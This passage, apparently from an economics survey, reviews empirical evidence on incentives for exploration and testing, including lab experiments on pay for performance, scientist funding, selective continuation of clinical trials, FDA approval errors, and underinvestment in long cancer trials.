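Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, ran laboratory experiments with 379 subjects. In the main experiment, each subject managed a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager described a profitable recipe for the business district. Subjects could fine-tune that recipe or look for something better elsewhere, though searching usually reduced profit at first. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe.

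Manso's earlier theory predicts that an agent explores most if he loses no pay for early failure and earns more for later success. Ederer and Manso randomly assigned the five payment rules shown in the table. The experiment's currency was the franc, worth one US cent.

| Payment | Subjects | Choices away from the business district, first ten periods | Subjects at the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
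| 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits in the last ten periods | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the experiment ends after ten periods if profits are low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs if it ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

This experiment directly tests a payment rule. Subjects who shared only in the later profits explored the most and made the highest average profit, 111 francs per period, compared with 102 for those on a fixed wage and 96 for those who shared in all profits. They were also paid the least. During the first ten periods, when they earned nothing, they spent more time on their decisions than subjects on a fixed wage did, although standard models of repeated effort predict that they would shirk.

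The poor result for the full profit share is harder to reconcile with the models in earlier sections. A subject who gets half of every period's profit faces the owner's problem at half scale, so he would explore as much as the owner wanted if he cared only about his average earnings and thinking took no effort. Ederer and Manso point to risk aversion, because the more risk-averse subjects were significantly less likely to end up at the school under this rule. They caution that risk aversion may stand in for some other trait, and that pessimism about untried locations would have the same effect. Either way, a contract that is efficient for an agent who cares only about average earnings may lead a cautious agent to explore too little.

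Subjects might also have read the contract as a hint about whether exploring was worthwhile. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-sharing rules and let a die decide which one applied. Of those assigned the share of later profits, 69 per cent finished at the school, and Ederer and Manso conclude that the incentives themselves still mattered.

The last two rows of the table concern early quitting. Subjects could avoid termination without exploring, and many played safe. Compensation for termination seems to have undone part of the damage, but the last column excludes subjects whose experiment ended early. If one counts every subject's location after ten periods, the benefit of compensation is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The payment resembles the reward for failure that Khalil and colleagues derived, but its purpose is to insure the agent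 rather than to keep a pessimistic agent honest.

### Funders that tolerate failure

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) looked for the same effect among working scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds biologists for about five years at a time, is lenient at the first review, and gives those it doesn't renew two more years of funding. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health lasts three to five years, funds a specified project, and is hard to renew without results.

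The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group came from 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still depended on outside grants, and was weighted to resemble the HHMI group. By the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and output of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The HHMI scientists also wrote on newer topics, and their topics changed more after the appointment.

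The shift in HHMI scientists' topics is better evidence of exploration than the rise in their unsuccessful papers. They published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which Azoulay and colleagues take as a sign of riskier projects. But their total output rose by about as much, so the share of such papers hardly changed.

HHMI picks people it expects to excel, and it also gives them money, prestige, detailed feedback and freedom to change direction. Weighting can correct for measured differences, such as earlier publications and grants, but not for promise that only the selection panel saw. Even if the programme caused the whole difference in outcomes, nobody could tell how much came from tolerating failure. The comparison is consistent with the laboratory result but does not test the payment rule separately.

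### Which trials companies continue

Almost every model of costly sampling predicts that an agent continues after good results and quits after bad ones. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for this pattern in 12,621 results from 4,977 trials in the public US registry. They converted each result to a z score, which measures its distance from "no effect", with 1.96 corresponding to the usual 5 per cent significance level.

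In company-sponsored trials, 45.7 per cent of the main results were significant in phase II, the middle stage of testing, and 70.6 per cent in phase III, the stage that matters most for approval. In trials sponsored by universities, government agencies and others outside industry, about 35 per cent were significant in each phase. The increase for companies could come from manipulating or hiding phase III results, or from dropping drugs with weak phase II results, which is called selective continuation.

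To separate the two, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. One more point on the phase II z score multiplied the odds of continuing by about 1.5 at the ten largest companies and by 1.3 at smaller ones. They then calculated how many phase III results should have been significant if selective continuation were the only difference between the phases.

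| Percentage points | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Due to selective continuation | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Unexplained | 3.4 | 18.4 |

Selective continuation accounts for nearly all of the rise at the largest companies but less than a third of it at the smaller ones. The frequency of the smaller companies' phase III results also jumps at the significance threshold, which suggests that some of these companies withhold unfavourable results. The frequency does not spike just above the threshold, so few companies seem to be manipulating results to make them significant.

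The calculation assumes that a drug's phase III score equals, on average, the phase II score of a similar trial. The actual average could be higher or lower. Phase III trials enrol more patients, which raises the score of a drug that works. But when a drug continues because of a good phase II result, that result was partly due to luck, so the drug's score should fall in phase III.

Wald's lone tester would also stop after bad results, so selective continuation is not evidence of a conflict of interest. The difference between large and small companies is more informative. In the models, an agent with lower sampling costs keeps testing longer. Large companies have more experience and can spread their costs, yet they abandoned more drugs, especially after weak results. Adda and colleagues suggest that the true cost of continuing is higher for large companies because they have other drugs to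 spend the money on.

They also don't show how many trials companies would stop running if disclosure rules were tighter. This effect made secrecy useful in Herresthal's model, and a regulator would need to know its size before requiring more disclosure.

### Firm size and approval errors

Other researchers have used firm size to study the regulator's mistakes. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does and can run one or two public experiments before applying for approval.

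The main prediction is that high testing costs lead the regulator to approve fewer bad drugs after short development but more after long development. If the first experiment succeeds and another would be expensive, even a company with a weak drug is tempted to apply at once. The regulator therefore distrusts early applications from high-cost companies and rejects more of them. After long development, a company that kept paying for expensive tests seems confident, so the regulator trusts it more.

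Carpenter and Ting assume that larger, more experienced companies have lower testing costs. They measure size by the number of drugs a company had previously put forward for human testing. So among large companies, the bigger ones should have more bad approvals after short development and fewer after long development.

The first analysis covered 196 drugs that the FDA approved from 1976 to 1985 and counted the lines of serious safety revisions later made to each label. Among drugs with short development, those from a company with 39 more previous drugs had 2.8 more lines of revisions. This estimate comes from only 18 drugs, and it is no longer statistically significant when the cutoff for "short" moves from six years to eight. Among drugs with long development, those from companies with more previous drugs had fewer lines of revisions, as predicted, but the difference was half a line or less.

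The second sample contained 1,071 more recent approvals. An approval counted as an error if the drug later left the market in at least one other highly developed country, as 6.1 per cent did. Among large companies' drugs with more than ten years of development, a standard increase in company size was associated with a fall of 9 percentage points in the error rate. If the effect were causal, it would remove 97 per cent of the errors in this group, which is hard to believe. The estimate uses 205 drugs, all from companies with at least one such withdrawal, because the method can't use the others. For shorter development times, the estimate had the predicted sign but was not significant.

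Company size also affects more than testing costs. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 drugs and attributed large companies' faster approvals mainly to the fact that the FDA knew them better from earlier applications and favoured early entrants to a disease market. A regulator who knows a company well may make fewer mistakes about its drugs, whatever its testing costs. If Adda and colleagues are right about alternative projects, large companies may not have the lower costs that the test requires.

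A 1992 law charged companies for reviews and used the money to speed them up. This made applying cheaper overall, because the gain from earlier sales far exceeded the fee. Carpenter and Ting predict fewer errors when applying is cheap, because the regulator then takes an application as a weaker sign of the company's confidence in its drug and rejects more. Shorter approval times were associated with fewer errors, but the association was statistically significant only when they defined an error as a drug that never entered five or more other developed countries. Companies may have stayed out of those markets for commercial reasons, and the FDA may have become better at detecting hazards over the same years.

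The same law may have caused errors in another way. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes later work by Carpenter and colleagues on drugs that the FDA approved just before its review deadlines. These drugs were not inherently riskier than others, and the researchers blamed the law for harming the agency's decisions. None of the models of falling standards include deadlines, but anyone comparing errors across drugs has to allow for them.

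None of this directly tests McClellan's prediction of more errors after long trials. Carpenter and Ting compare companies of different sizes within the short-development and long-development groups, but do not test which group has more errors overall. Months of development are also a crude measure of evidence, because a company may have spent some of them waiting for money or patients.

### Trials that take too long

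A company may never start a trial if the required evidence takes too long to gather. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studies this with cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Companies usually have to show that a cancer drug prolongs life, so trials take longer when patients survive longer. The paper compares a privately sponsored prostate cancer trial in patients with advanced disease, which took 3 years, with a publicly funded one in patients at an early stage, which took 18 years.

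The same pattern holds across the registry. There were nearly 12,000 trials for metastatic cancers, which have a five-year survival rate of about 10 per cent, and just over 6,000 for localised cancers, which have a rate of about 70 per cent. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Early cancers may offer fewer scientific opportunities. Budish and colleagues address this with cancers for which companies may use a surrogate endpoint, an outcome other than survival that can be observed sooner. Among those cancers, longer survival is not associated with fewer trials. They interpret this as causal evidence that shorter trials lead to more research. But regulators did not choose these cancers at random, so the cancers may differ from the rest in other ways.

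Public funders also run fewer trials when the trials are long, as they should if faster results are worth more. But the drop is significantly steeper for private companies, which suggests that private incentives are distorted. Budish and colleagues can't separate the effect of impatient management from that of patents, which usually start to run long before a drug reaches the market. They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials.

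This is the best field evidence that companies respond to what the regulator demands. It bears on the participation constraint and supports the idea behind lenient standards, that easier approval brings in research that would otherwise not happen. However, it concerns how long a trial takes, not how strong the evidence must be for the regulator to approve. The paper also discusses subsidies for long projects, but only through its theoretical model.

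The models also assume that approval is valuable to the company. Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite, in *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size*, measured part of that value for drugs already on sale. When the FDA approved a drug for another disease, the share of patients with that disease who took it rose by 4.1 percentage points. Doctors could already prescribe these drugs for the new use, so the figure understates what a first approval is worth.

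### How closely drug approval follows the models

The second trials that McClellan takes as a sign of a falling standard could also occur under a constant one. Real trials usually enrol a planned number of patients, and one can fail while the evidence is still inconclusive. In the running example, when samples cost 0.02, a principal who ran the tests herself would still want more evidence at odds of 1:2. If a trial ended there, she would order another without lowering her standard.

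Distinguishing the two explanations would require adding up all the evidence on each approved drug, including its failed trials. If the standard falls, drugs that failed at first would be approved on weaker total evidence. McClellan's published article compares the model with FDA practice but does not include this test.

The FDA's expedited programmes, which date from 1988 and 1992, could also be explained by the urgency of treating serious diseases. Even a regulator who ran all the trials herself would accept weaker evidence for drugs against these diseases, because patients lose more by waiting. McClellan suggests extending the programmes to less serious conditions. If the FDA did so and let companies choose their track, researchers could see whether more confident companies choose differently from less confident ones.

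The assumption that the FDA can commit is easier to defend. McClellan points out that the agency deals with a long series of drugs, so if it broke its word on one, companies would expect the same on the next and invest less in testing. Still, the agency can announce a new evidence policy, as it did in February 2026, and a company in the middle of a ten-year programme has to allow for that possibility.

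No field study seems to have directly tested any of the optimal schemes: a standard that falls after bad results, a fast track that companies choose for themselves, milestone payments for evidence, or a refund on approval. Laboratory experiments in which one person pays for each sample and another decides on approval also appear scarce. The 2026 experiment by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues concerns selective disclosure instead.

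A laboratory test of the refund would need a comparison group. A refund on approval makes an agent more willing to continue the more he has spent, but so would a reluctance to write off losses. The experimenter would therefore have to give other subjects a fixed payment per sample, under which past spending should make no difference, and check whether they also become more willing to continue as they spend more.
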